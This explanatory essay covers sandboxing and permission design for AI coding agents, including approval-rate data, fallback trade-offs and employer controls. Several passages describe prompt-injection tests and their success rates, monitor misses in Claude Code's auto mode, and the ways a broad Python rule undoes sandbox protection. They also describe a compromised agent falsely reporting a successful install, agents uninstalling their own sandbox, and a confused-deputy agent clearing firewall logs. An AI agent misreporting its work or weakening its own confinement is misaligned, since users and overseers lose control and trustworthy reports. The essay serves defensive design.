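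A refused prompt doesn't normally trigger cloud execution. Developers have to choose Docker's cloud sandboxes, and Anthropic moved new Cowork tasks to its servers for everyone on a personal plan, including people who had already approved the local service.

The fallbacks also give people different reasons to approve. When people decline the prompt in Anthropic's Windows installer, they see a message that Claude needs administrator access for "full features". If they install Claude without Cowork, they immediately lose a feature they may have wanted. Someone who declines in Codex gets an agent that works much as before, and the missing protection matters only if something goes wrong later. More people therefore probably approve Anthropic's request, though many of them will be thinking of the feature and not of their safety.

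### How people answered UAC prompts

The largest set of figures on UAC prompts comes from Microsoft's Ben Fathi, who in 2008 reported data from customers who had agreed to share it. Home users with administrator accounts approved 89% of prompts in Windows Vista, and 91% after its first major update.

Most of those approvals were probably correct, because people usually see a UAC prompt just after they have started an installer or changed a setting. But many people might have approved a harmful request just as readily. In one of Microsoft's laboratory studies, only 13% of participants could give specific details about why they had seen a prompt, and some didn't remember seeing one.

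During this period, the share of sessions with at least one UAC prompt fell from 50% to 33%, partly because developers fixed programs that had requested administrator rights without needing them. The approval rate didn't fall, so there is no sign that seeing fewer prompts made people more selective.

Clearer prompts may help more. Microsoft tested new designs that highlighted verified publishers and showed where a file came from, and 83% of participants could then explain why they were seeing the prompt. Fathi didn't report whether participants refused harmful requests more often.

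Motiee, Hawkey and Beznosov (2010) studied the same problem through a user study and interviews with 45 Windows users. All 45 used an administrator account, and 91% didn't know the benefits of a standard account or the risks of an administrator one. The researchers judged that 69% didn't use UAC correctly. Motiee's thesis, *Towards supporting users in assessing the risk in privilege elevation*, includes this study and a later one, with 48 people, on which details help users judge a prompt.

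Forty-five people are too few to give a reliable percentage for all Windows users. But Microsoft's data showed a similar pattern, since 75% of the computers it covered had just one account, with full administrator rights. If that is still roughly true of home computers, most people who install an agent at home can approve the setup themselves if they want to, while employees with standard accounts can't.

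### What agent users do

Newer evidence is mostly about agents' permission prompts. Approving one doesn't normally give a program administrator rights, and a busy developer may answer dozens a day, while a UAC prompt for a sandbox should appear about once. The figures therefore show how carefully people read security prompts while working, but not how many would approve a sandbox that needs administrator rights.

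The most detailed measurements are in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August:

| Behaviour in Claude Code | Share |
|---|---|
| Permission prompts that users approved | 97% |
| Plans that users rejected when Claude asked for approval | 39% |
| Active command-line users who had written a rule to approve some shell commands automatically (June 2026) | 49.5% |
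| Users who had tried bypass mode, which turns off permission prompts, or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command | 62% |
| Interactive sessions that started in bypass mode | 25% |

The 97% is slightly higher than the roughly 93% that Anthropic reported in May. The contrast with plans is more informative, because it suggests that people who click through command prompts will stop and disagree when they see something they can evaluate. The 39% doesn't measure caution alone, though, since a user may reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

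The 62% combines a drastic step with a mild one, since clicking "don't ask again" might only exempt a single harmless command. Some automatic rules are much broader and approve a whole interpreter, such as Python. A Python program can do almost anything its user can, so such a rule comes close to approving every command. Anthropic gives a figure of 43% for these rules but doesn't make clear whether that is a share of all users or only of those with rules.

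According to Anthropic's documentation, these rules also allow retries outside the sandbox, so a rule for all Python commands can undo much of the sandbox's protection. Auto mode ignores rules this broad.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* helps explain why people turn prompts off. A user who is tired of them can set up the sandbox, which needs more configuration for each new capability, or start Claude Code in bypass mode, which disables every prompt. Bypass mode takes one line to turn on but is unsafe in most situations. Some of the sessions that began in bypass mode may have run inside a container or virtual machine, where skipping prompts is easier to justify. Anthropic doesn't say how many did, or how many users had turned on the sandbox.

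A sandbox can save people time too. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, reported in February 2026 that its sandboxed agents stopped 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. Like the 84% fall in prompts at Anthropic, this figure measures interruptions, not safety. It still gives vendors a better argument for the administrator step than safety does, because users notice the drop in interruptions on the first day and may never notice an attack that the sandbox stopped.

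Anthropic also paid for a study in which 1,053 professional testers used a coding agent in a purpose-built environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which the agent never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command.

The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in their sessions, and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A sandbox installer that shows one UAC prompt avoids most of this fatigue. But testers let most dangerous commands through even early on, so a rare prompt won't necessarily get a careful answer.

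The testers weren't working on their own projects and risked nothing by clicking yes, which may have made them less careful than usual. In auto mode, where a second model instead of the user reviews the agent's actions, Claude Code blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published the study to support making auto mode the default. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often auto mode would have blocked harmless ones.

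People who can't or won't install a strong sandbox can use auto mode instead, because it doesn't need an administrator. It is useful as an extra check, but it doesn't catch every attack. When Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested it with synthetic attacks, it missed 12% of them, and it still missed 7% after Anthropic improved it. If auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

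The reviewing model also has to judge a command before its effects are known, so it can approve Alice's Python tests, which include a malicious package, as easily as she can. A sandbox can still block the package's connection when the tests run.

### What agent users report

Unlike usage data, surveys can show what people were worried about when they clicked, but they depend on honest and accurate answers. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (November 2026) found that most developers were very or extremely concerned about the risks of coding agents. For example, 68% were this concerned about leaking secrets, 64% about agents with excessive permissions and 62% about unsafe commands.

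Their concern didn't consistently make them more careful about approving actions. Among developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Reviewing code more carefully than actions is partly backwards, because a developer can fix bad code before releasing it but often can't undo a command that has deleted a database or sent a password to a stranger.

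People who use agents heavily may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions, which could hide a link between knowing about incidents and approving more carefully. The researchers adjusted for how often and how long developers had used agents, and still found no association. Developers working in safety-critical settings reported more approvals without close review than other developers for six of the seven types of action in the survey.

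The approvals were not necessarily mistakes, since an experienced developer may recognise a safe command at a glance. But people tend to describe themselves as more careful than they are, so the true rate of unread approvals could be higher than reported. The survey's main lesson for sandbox makers is that warning developers about risks they already know is unlikely to change their behaviour much.

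There is little research on how people decide whether to grant these requests. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (October 2026), no earlier study had examined how developers understand and decide on individual requests from coding agents as they arise. Its literature review notes that a developer has to judge both what an operation would do and whether it fits the task they gave the agent. A request for an elevated sandbox is arguably harder to assess, because the user also has to judge what the installer will leave on the computer.

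### How many people finish the setup

No vendor appears to publish the share of users who complete an elevated sandbox setup. Wiesen gives no such figure for Codex, but OpenAI counts cancelled UAC prompts, so it probably has at least some of the data.

Microsoft's old approval rates don't show how many people would get Codex's elevated sandbox. The rates are shares of prompts rather than people, and they cover only people who already had administrator accounts. Someone can also approve Codex's prompt and still not get the elevated sandbox, because company policy can block a later step.

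The closest published evidence is about installing a web browser. According to Mozilla's *An Improved Experience for 2,000,000 non-Firefox Users* (2009), more than 50,000 people a day were downloading Firefox without finishing the installation. For one day that March, Mozilla asked people who cancelled the installer why they had done so. A common complaint was that they weren't allowed to write to the installation folder.

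Mozilla changed the next version of the installer to request elevation when a user without administrator rights needed it, and to install Firefox in a folder the user could write to if the usual one was restricted. Mozilla repeated the survey for a day in July and received over 400 responses. The folder complaint had almost disappeared, and the company estimated that the problem had been affecting 5,000 people a day.

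Mozilla made both changes at once, so the survey can't show whether the request or the fallback helped more. The survey also included only people who cancelled and chose to comment. Still, it is good evidence that a working fallback stops people from giving up.

Firefox users lose very little by refusing administrator rights. Mozilla's *Stub Installer Configuration* explains that if someone rejects the UAC prompt, the installer sets up the browser for that person alone. They can still browse the web just as well. Codex's fallback lacks part of the protection that the administrator rights were meant to provide, so an agent maker can't assume from a high installation rate that most users are well protected.

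Firefox also shows that vendors could collect the missing figures. Mozilla's *Install Ping* lists the data its installer reports, including a single yes-or-no value for whether the user had administrator privileges and accepted the prompt. A "no" doesn't distinguish people who refused from people who had no rights to grant. Agent makers would need to count them separately, because a better explanation might persuade people who refused but can't help people without the rights.

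### Why refusal can be reasonable

A user who refuses an elevation prompt may be right to do so even if the program is genuine, because the user often can't tell whether it is.

Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2012), in *Operating System Framed in Case of Mistaken Identity*, tested how people respond to fake password requests. They recruited 504 people in the United States online and paid them to review three web games. The researchers secretly ran the third site, which told visitors that they needed to install well-known software from Microsoft or Apple, then showed a fake version of the window that Windows or macOS uses to request a password. In the most effective versions, over 20% of participants entered a password that they later admitted was real.

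Only 35.3% of the people who didn't enter their passwords said they had realized the window might be a trick to steal them. More of them said they worried about the effects of installing the software, even though it came from the company that had made their operating system. Their caution kept their passwords safe, although they were wrong about the danger.

Windows and macOS have changed since 2012, and the experiment tested imitation password prompts rather than real UAC prompts. Windows dims the rest of the screen behind a real UAC prompt, but this helps only people who notice when the dimming is missing.

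Criminals have also disguised malware as protection. The security company Symantec counted 43 million attempts to install fake security software in the year to June 2009, according to Bravo-Lillo and colleagues. In data that other researchers recovered from criminals' servers, 7.7% of people who saw a fake virus scan began the download. A real agent sandbox can look much the same to an ordinary user, because it is also an unfamiliar program that offers protection and asks for control of the whole computer.

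Genuine products carry risks too. The 2026 flaws in Cowork's privileged service and in security products from CrowdStrike, Avast and others were unintentional, but the products' privileges made them worth exploiting.

Some people also have little to gain from the elevated sandbox. If Alice uses Codex only for open-source code on a spare laptop with no passwords or private files, a malicious test would find little to steal. She could reasonably choose the unelevated sandbox to avoid adding accounts and firewall rules to the computer. Refusing administrator rights is harder to defend if she keeps confidential files on the laptop and then turns on Full Access because the prompts annoy her.

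### How refusals affect which design is safer

A stronger sandbox can protect people less overall if many of them never install it. The following example shows when that happens, using invented numbers that aren't estimates for Codex or any other product.

Suppose the average user of an agent without a sandbox loses 100 units over some period. An unelevated sandbox reduces this loss to 40, and an elevated one reduces it to 10. The elevated sandbox's privileged component, which includes the installer and anything it leaves behind, adds a risk of 5, for a total of 15.

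The example makes four assumptions:

- Everyone can install the unelevated sandbox, and it works.
- People who complete the elevated setup face the same risks as people who don't.
- Everyone keeps using the agent in the same way, whichever sandbox they have.
- Only people who complete the elevated setup bear the risk from the privileged component.

If a company offers only the unelevated sandbox, the average loss is 40. If it offers only the elevated one, and people who don't complete the setup run the agent without a sandbox, the average depends on *p*, the share who complete it:

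15*p* + 100(1 − *p*) = 100 − 85*p*

This is below 40 when *p* is greater than 60/85, or about 71%. If fewer people than that complete the setup, the company would do better to offer everyone the weaker sandbox.

The result changes if people who don't complete the setup get the unelevated sandbox instead:

15*p* + 40(1 − *p*) = 40 − 25*p*

This is below 40 whenever *p* is above zero, because each person who completes the setup lowers the average and nobody ends up worse off than with the unelevated sandbox.

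| Share who complete the elevated setup | Elevated only, otherwise no sandbox | Unelevated only | Elevated, otherwise unelevated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83 | 40 | 35 |
| 50% | 57.5 | 40 | 27.5 |
| 70% | 40.5 | 40 | 22.5 |
| 90% | 23.5 | 40 | 17.5 |

An easy fallback might make people less willing to approve the stronger sandbox, but it can still be worth offering even if quite a few fewer people approve. Suppose 90% would complete the setup if the alternative were no sandbox, for an average loss of 23.5. With the fallback available, completion could drop to 66% before the average loss rose to the same level.

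The assumption that everyone faces the same risks is probably the least realistic. Employees with locked-down laptops are among the least able to complete the setup, and they may also have the most confidential files. If so, counting users would overstate the design's benefit, because the people left with the weaker sandbox would have the most to lose.

The balance also depends on how often the agent causes harm. In tests that Anthropic commissioned, Trajectory Labs planted malicious instructions in material that agents had to read. With Claude Code's prompts turned off and no extra safeguards, an average of 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, compared with 19.03% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's Full Access mode. These tests cover only one type of risk, and Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, but they suggest that the harm from running agents without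 a sandbox could differ greatly between models.

Suppose a better model reduced every loss caused by the agent by nine-tenths but left the risk from the privileged component at 5. The average loss would be 10 without a sandbox, 4 with the unelevated one and 6 with the elevated one. The unelevated sandbox would be safer even for people willing to approve the prompt. If the agent's losses keep their original proportions, the unelevated sandbox becomes safer once they fall below a sixth of their starting level.

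Withholding the feature, as Anthropic does with local Cowork tasks, prevents people from losing anything to the agent, but they also lose the value of the work they wanted done. Some of them will switch to an agent without a sandbox, at a loss of 100 each. Fewer than 40% would have to switch for withholding the feature to lead to smaller losses than giving the unelevated sandbox to everyone who doesn't complete the setup. Anthropic hasn't published how many people who can't install Cowork go on to use Claude Code without its sandbox.

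## Who should approve, install and control the safeguards

When Alice clicks yes on Codex's UAC prompt, she makes only one of the decisions that determine how well the sandbox will protect her. Authority over a safeguard consists of four powers, and different people can hold them:

- approving elevation, so that an installer can run with administrator rights;
- supplying the installer, which includes writing, signing and updating it;
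- setting the rules, such as which files and websites the agent may reach;
- changing or removing the safeguard later.

Alice approves the installation on her own laptop and can remove the sandbox. OpenAI supplies the installer and chooses the default rules. At Ben's company, the IT staff approve Cowork's service and can remove it. Anthropic supplies the service and can keep changing it unless the IT staff turn off automatic updates. Ben chooses which folders to connect, so he sets some of the rules even though he couldn't have installed the service himself.

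Approval gets the most attention because Windows shows a prompt for it, but a year after installation, whoever supplies the updates may have had more influence over the computer than the person who approved the installation.

### Comparing the candidates

| Candidate | What they know best | What may bias them | Who can hold them to account | What they can undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | The task and the value of the files | Wanting to finish quickly | At work, their employer; at home, nobody | Anything, if they are an administrator |
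| Employer's IT staff | The company's computers and policies | Fear of blame, and of support calls | The employer | Changes on every computer they manage |
| Agent vendor | The agent and its installer | Wanting people to use the agent | Customers | Its own software, through updates |
| Operating-system supplier | The kernel and its permissions | Its own competing products | Customers and regulators | Almost anything, through system updates |
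| Independent security supplier | Attacks on other customers | Wanting to sell more security software | Customers | Its own software |
| The agent | The commands it is about to run | Its instructions, including an attacker's | Nobody directly | Whatever its permissions allow |

Someone who runs an agent on her own files bears the loss if it leaks them, and she knows best what they are worth. That is a good reason to let her decide whether to install a privileged sandbox and which folders the agent may use. But knowing what her files are worth doesn't help her judge whether a particular firewall rule is safe. Most testers in Anthropic's study let even a plainly dangerous command through.

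An employer's IT staff can test an installer on ten laptops before putting it on a thousand, and can reverse a bad change on all of them. But they could lose their jobs over a leak, while few people will blame them for work that didn't get done because they refused a tool. A cautious department may therefore reject a strong sandbox, leaving its developers to use a weaker one or to run an agent without the department's knowledge.

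The vendor understands the installer best and can fix faults that customers can't, as OpenAI did when setup failed on non-English versions of Windows. But the vendor also sells the agent and may lose customers if its sandbox blocks their work. Claude Code's lenient sandbox defaults may be defensible, but they also suit Anthropic's interest in keeping users. Someone other than the vendor should therefore decide whether a fallback is good enough for confidential files.

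Microsoft and Apple can often make a separate installer unnecessary by building isolation into the operating system. The main objection is that Alice can't easily replace either company if it makes a poor decision.

An independent security company has less reason than the agent's developer to excuse the agent's faults. But its product usually needs administrator rights too, and a fault in such a product can do a lot of damage, as CrowdStrike's faulty update did. Outsiders can also help without those rights, as Apollo Research did by testing Claude Code's auto mode.

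Someone with no IT department who needs to install safeguards late at night can get help only from the agent. It can read the installation guide, work out which version of Linux the computer runs and write the right command. But it may also be following instructions that an attacker hid in a web page it has just read.

I think the powers should be split. The computer's owner, or the IT staff acting for an employer, should approve the safeguard and be able to remove it. The operating system's supplier should provide it if possible, and otherwise the agent's vendor should. The owner should set the limits, which the user can make stricter. The agent should hold none of the four powers, though it can help the people who do.

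### How employers control the rules

Makers of coding agents already let employers set rules centrally, but they differ in how much an employee can still change.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the rules come from | A file installed through MDM, or Anthropic's servers | OpenAI's cloud, macOS managed preferences or a local file | A file in the employer's GitHub repository, with separate sandbox policies in preview |
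| What they override | Yes-or-no settings, and any lists the employer locks | Choices outside the permitted set | Users' own settings files, for the settings GitHub supports |
| What an employee can still loosen | Which commands run outside the sandbox, and which folders are writable | Anything the requirements leave open | Anything the managed rules don't cover |

In Claude Code, an employer's yes-or-no settings, such as whether the sandbox is on, override Chloe's, but Claude Code combines the employer's lists with hers. For example, if her employer stops sandboxed commands from reading her home folder except for one project, Chloe can add more exceptions unless the employer sets `allowManagedReadPathsOnly`. A similar setting, `allowManagedDomainsOnly`, stops her from adding websites to the allowed list.

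Anthropic provides no such lock for the list of commands that run outside the sandbox. Even if her employer requires the sandbox, Chloe can add `python *` to her personal settings to let simple Python commands run with her full access. Claude Code still applies its permission rules to these commands, so she may see a permission prompt. An employer who reads only the managed settings would not know about the exception.

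Claude Code is stricter about settings that come with a project, which may be from a stranger. If the employer forbids Claude from retrying commands outside the sandbox, the sandbox becomes "admin-required". Claude Code then ignores any setting in the project's files that would loosen the sandbox, but still accepts extra restrictions. This distinction is sensible because Chloe's employer has more reason to trust her than project files she downloaded.

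An admin-required sandbox has the odd side effect of making some user approvals apply more widely. If Chloe approves a website and chooses "don't ask again", Claude Code normally saves the approval for the current project. In an admin-required sandbox, it saves the approval in her personal settings, so it applies to all her projects.

Employers also have to choose how to deliver the rules. Settings from Anthropic's servers apply to everyone in the organisation, so a rule that Claude Code must not start without its sandbox would lock out people on native Windows. A company with several kinds of computer can instead use MDM to install the rule only on Macs and Linux machines.

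Codex keeps users' preferences in `config.toml` and the employer's requirements in `requirements.toml`. OpenAI (2026) calls the requirements "admin-enforced controls that users cannot override". In an example from OpenAI's own use of Codex, employees can choose a read-only sandbox or one that can write to the workspace, but not Full Access. The same file blocks pastebin.com, where anyone can post text, and allows OpenAI's own sites without a prompt. OpenAI uses local files and macOS preferences to test different rules with different teams.

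Codex can also have a second model review requests to leave the sandbox. Employers can restrict the use of this reviewer and write part of its policy, which overrides an employee's version, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. An employer's network requirements can limit where commands connect, but can't give commands network access when the sandbox has it turned off.

A list of permitted options is easier to audit than Claude Code's combined lists, because the employer can see every option an employee could choose. It works less well for unanticipated exceptions, because an employee who needs one has to wait for someone to change the requirements.

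GitHub keeps an employer's rules for Copilot in a file called `managed-settings.json`. According to GitHub's *Enterprise managed-settings.json is generally available*, Copilot downloads the rules each time a user signs in, holds them in memory and refreshes them every hour. At that release, the file supported five settings. One stopped employees from bypassing permission prompts, but none controlled the sandbox.

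GitHub manages the sandbox through separate policies, which it has previewed in its plugin for JetBrains' code editors. The plugin locks and labels the controls an employer has set, and GitHub added a diagnostic tool for checking whether the policies are working on a developer's own computer. Chloe can then tell whether a refusal comes from company policy or a fault.

GitHub explained that, during another preview, an organisation's owner had to turn on access to Copilot's sandboxes before members could use them. A developer with a suitable computer could therefore have gone without the sandbox only because the owner had overlooked the setting.

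Central rules are reliable only if employees don't have administrator rights on their computers. Someone with those rights can edit or delete a rules file, at least until the MDM software replaces it. Copilot's downloaded rules leave no such file to edit, but a local administrator could interfere with the download or replace the program that applies the rules.

Even a standard user may be able to install a different agent in their own folder, and that agent won't read the settings for Claude Code or Codex. An employer that wants firm limits therefore has to give its staff standard accounts and control which programs they can run. Otherwise the managed settings are still useful, but mainly for preventing accidents.

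### Can an agent help install its own limits?

Apache Magpie, an open-source framework of instructions and tools for coding agents, lets an agent guide the installation of its own sandbox. The framework's developers take confinement seriously because the agents may handle reports of security flaws that aren't public yet. According to Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup*, a user opens Claude Code and starts a "skill", a set of written instructions for the agent. The agent then takes the user through these steps:

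1. On Linux, install bubblewrap and `socat`.
2. Turn on the sandbox and stop shell commands from reading most of the home folder.
3. Start the agent with fewer environment variables, since these can contain passwords.
4. Add a status line that shows when a session has no sandbox.

The agent shows each command that needs `sudo` and each change to a settings or shell startup file, then waits for approval. A separate skill checks the finished setup. The guide also gives the commands for people who would rather do this themselves.

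The agent could do three different jobs here, and they carry different risks.

An agent needs no special rights to write a command for Alice to run, but she may run a bad one because she doesn't understand it. Magpie reduces this risk by publishing the commands in its guide, so she can compare the agent's version with the guide's. If the guide's commands install two packages and the agent's version also adds an unfamiliar download site, she has a reason to stop.

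**Running commands with borrowed rights** is riskier, partly because the agent isn't yet confined by the sandbox it is installing. On many systems, `sudo` remembers a password for several minutes. If Alice enters hers in a terminal that the agent can use, a later command might run as root without another password prompt. Magpie's approval step helps, but it relies on her reading every command. She can avoid the problem by copying the `sudo` command into a separate terminal and running it there.

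When Claude Code's sandbox is on, shell commands inside it can't edit its settings files. Users can't exempt these files individually and can remove the protection only by turning off all the sandbox's limits on files. This makes it less dangerous for an agent to borrow a user's authority, because a sandboxed command can't use that authority to weaken the sandbox later.

An agent that makes a mistake while installing a sandbox could repeat it when checking its work, and a compromised agent could report success whatever happened. A better test than the agent's own report is to try an action that the sandbox should block and see whether it does.

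In Claude Code, the user normally has to ask Claude to run this test, because commands that people type themselves usually run outside the sandbox. For example, Alice could ask Claude to create a file called `sandbox-probe` in her home folder. If the file appears, the sandbox has failed. If it doesn't, the sandbox may have blocked the command, or Claude may never have run it. Codex's arrangement is better because its `codex sandbox` command lets Alice run a test of her choice inside the sandbox without involving the model.

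Magpie's checking skill also fails if Claude Code is older than a minimum version. An agent following a skill could still misreport the result, so Alice should run at least one test herself.

Magpie lets an agent find updates but not install them. A scheduled agent can run a script each week that lists new versions of `bubblewrap` and `socat`, and a maintainer decides whether to adopt them. By default, the project waits seven days after a release before adopting it, which gives other people time to notice a fault or tampering. It shortened the wait for `bubblewrap` to one day. It doesn't wait for new versions of Claude Code, because they contain the latest security fixes. Users therefore have to trust Anthropic's newest release on the day it appears.

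A person still needs to judge the rules. Magpie's own configuration lets GitHub's command-line tool run outside the sandbox, because the tool needs a saved login that the sandbox blocks. The developers wrote down their reasons and require approval for commands that change anything. An agent could suggest the same exception for convenience, so someone should review the agent's reasons before accepting the exception.

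### Splitting approval between two people

Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 principles include separation of privilege, under which a lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one, if different people hold the keys. One of their examples is a bank's safe-deposit box. Chloe could request an exception to her agent's sandbox, and a colleague in the security team could approve it. An attacker who controlled the agent would then also have to fool the colleague.

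Copilot's rules suit this well because they are in a GitHub repository, where employers can require a second person to review each change. The repository also records who changed what and makes it easy to restore an earlier version. Without the review, anyone who can save changes to the main branch can rewrite the rules for the whole company. An agent that can use that person's GitHub login can do the same, and Copilot could apply the new rules within an hour.

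If Chloe waits three days for a second approval to use one website, she will look for a way around the sandbox. Employers could require a second approval only for changes that are hard to undo or affect many people, such as installing a service on every laptop.

### Limiting how long administrator rights last

Under ordinary UAC, an administrator's everyday programs and elevated programs share one account. Windows Administrator protection is a newer alternative. When it is on, Alice approves a program with Windows Hello, using a PIN, a fingerprint or her face. According to Microsoft's *Administrator protection*, Windows then runs the program under a hidden administrator account with its own profile and destroys the access token when the program ends. This makes it harder for malware in Alice's ordinary account to tamper with an elevated program.

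Microsoft began releasing the current version of Administrator Protection in a preview update, which *KB5120998 Windows 11 Cumulative Update Preview* dates to 27 August 2026. The feature is off by default. Microsoft's earlier documentation called it a security boundary, but the current version isn't a formal one, according to Brink's *Enable or Disable Administrator Protection for Admin Approval Mode in Windows 11*. *CVE-2026-42829* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes a flaw that let someone with access to a computer bypass the feature. On Windows 11 24H2 and 25H2, the flaw affected only builds older than the August release.

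Many people who run agents can't easily use Administrator protection, because Microsoft advises against it on computers that need Hyper-V or WSL. This affects Windows users who run Claude Code's sandbox in WSL2 and most of those who use Podman. Installers could also change settings for the hidden account instead of the user's own. For example, Podman's preparation command adds the "current user" to a group, and with Administrator protection on, that might be the hidden account instead of Alice's.

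Commenters on Brink's guide reported that software from AMD, Logitech and Intel asked for administrator rights when they signed in. If Alice sees several such requests every morning, she may give less thought to a request to install an agent's sandbox.

Time limits also don't affect what an installer leaves behind, so other measures have to deal with that.

An installer's digital signature lets Windows check who published the file and whether anyone has altered it since it was signed. This protects Alice from a fake Codex installer passed off as OpenAI's, provided she reads the publisher's name. The signature doesn't show what the real installer will change or whether the publisher made a mistake.

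**Change logs.** Administrator protection can record who requested elevation, which program they ran, how they proved their identity and whether Windows granted the request. These records would help an IT department find out who installed a sandbox, but they don't list what the installer changed. The installer should log its own changes where the agent can't edit them.

An installer with such a list could also remove everything on it. Podman's reset command does nearly this, but Codex has no published equivalent. People have less to fear from trying an installation they know they can undo. Removal should need the same approval as installation, since otherwise an agent could uninstall its own sandbox.

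### What government guidance covers

The fullest official advice on agents' privileges comes from six security agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced it on 1 May. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the agencies recommend that organisations:

- give each agent only the permissions its task requires;
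- stop agents from changing their own privileges;
- issue credentials for powerful actions only when an agent needs them;
- record changes to privileges, and keep agents from editing the logs;
- have people, and never the agent, decide which actions need human approval.

One example shows why an agent shouldn't manage security software with broad rights. A company gives an agent permission to change files on all its computers so that it can install updates. A malicious employee outside the IT team asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because its permissions allow it. An agent with permission to install and adjust sandboxes could also become a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its permissions for someone who lacks them.

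The agencies don't discuss who should approve an installer that needs administrator rights, or what a product should do if the user refuses. Two of their principles are relevant to fallbacks: agents should stop and ask a person when a situation is uncertain, and systems should keep some functions working when others fail. Cowork's local version does roughly this when its virtual machine can't start. Codex's unelevated sandbox fits the advice less well, because Codex keeps running commands there with weaker protection.

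The advice is still current. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security published its edition of *Careful adoption of agentic AI* in July 2026 and updated it in September.

In October, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The agencies recommend a strict list of permitted network destinations and a monitored gateway for any traffic. They also advise testing controls before use and expecting agents to find and exploit setup mistakes. That is a good reason to check a sandbox after installation instead of trusting a success message. Their list of technical controls doesn't cover who should hold administrator rights during setup.

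NIST, the US standards institute, is also publishing a series on how systems should identify agents and decide what they may do. The series includes *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). On Windows, giving an agent its own identity can require an administrator.

### A managed work laptop

Chloe's employer should install the safeguard before she needs it. Its IT staff can approve the installer once, test it on a few laptops and then distribute it through MDM. Chloe keeps her standard account, so neither she nor an agent running under it can normally remove the sandbox's accounts, services or firewall rules.

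The security team should set the outer limits. For Codex, it could remove Full Access from the permitted options and also rule out the unelevated sandbox for people who handle confidential data. For Claude Code, it could turn the sandbox on, stop the program from starting without it and lock the list of websites. It would also have to check employees' own settings from time to time, because it can't lock the list of commands that run outside the sandbox.

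Chloe should be able to choose tighter limits without asking anyone, and she needs a quick way to request looser ones. She knows which websites her project uses, while the security team knows which company files would be most damaging to lose. A target response time, perhaps one working day, would make her less likely to look for another agent.

Many companies give developers administrator rights because developers need them for their work. At such a company, Chloe could change most of the settings her employer has put on her laptop, and so could an unsandboxed agent that tricked her into entering her password. Her employer could still use managed settings to prevent mistakes, but should keep its most confidential work on a server or virtual machine that she doesn't administer.

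### A personal computer with one administrator

Alice mostly controls her own laptop, with no IT department to advise her and nobody else to notice a poor choice. She can separate her roles by creating an administrator account for installing software and using a standard account for everything else, including her agents. Removing a system-wide safeguard will then require a password that she rarely types. This also works on computers with WSL2, where Microsoft advises against Administrator protection.

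Her first choice should be a sandbox that needs no new installer, such as Claude Code's on a Mac or Copilot's on an up-to-date Windows computer. If she needs Codex's elevated sandbox, she can download Codex from OpenAI or the Microsoft Store, run the setup herself and check the publisher's name on the UAC prompt. An agent can explain the steps or help with an error message, but she should type the administrator password only into Windows' own prompt. Afterwards, she can use `codex sandbox` to check that a direct connection fails.

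Alice can also make some limits harder to undo by accident. Since version 2.1.285, if she turns off Claude Code's retries outside the sandbox in her personal settings, a project's files can't turn them back on.

The user will always be able to remove the sandbox, and she should be, since the computer is hers. She is most likely to do it late in the evening, when a command has failed for the fifth time and Full Access would make the error go away. A separate administrator password won't prevent that, because she can turn on Full Access without one. She could decide in advance to move work that needs Full Access to a virtual machine or a spare laptop, where a mistake would do less damage.
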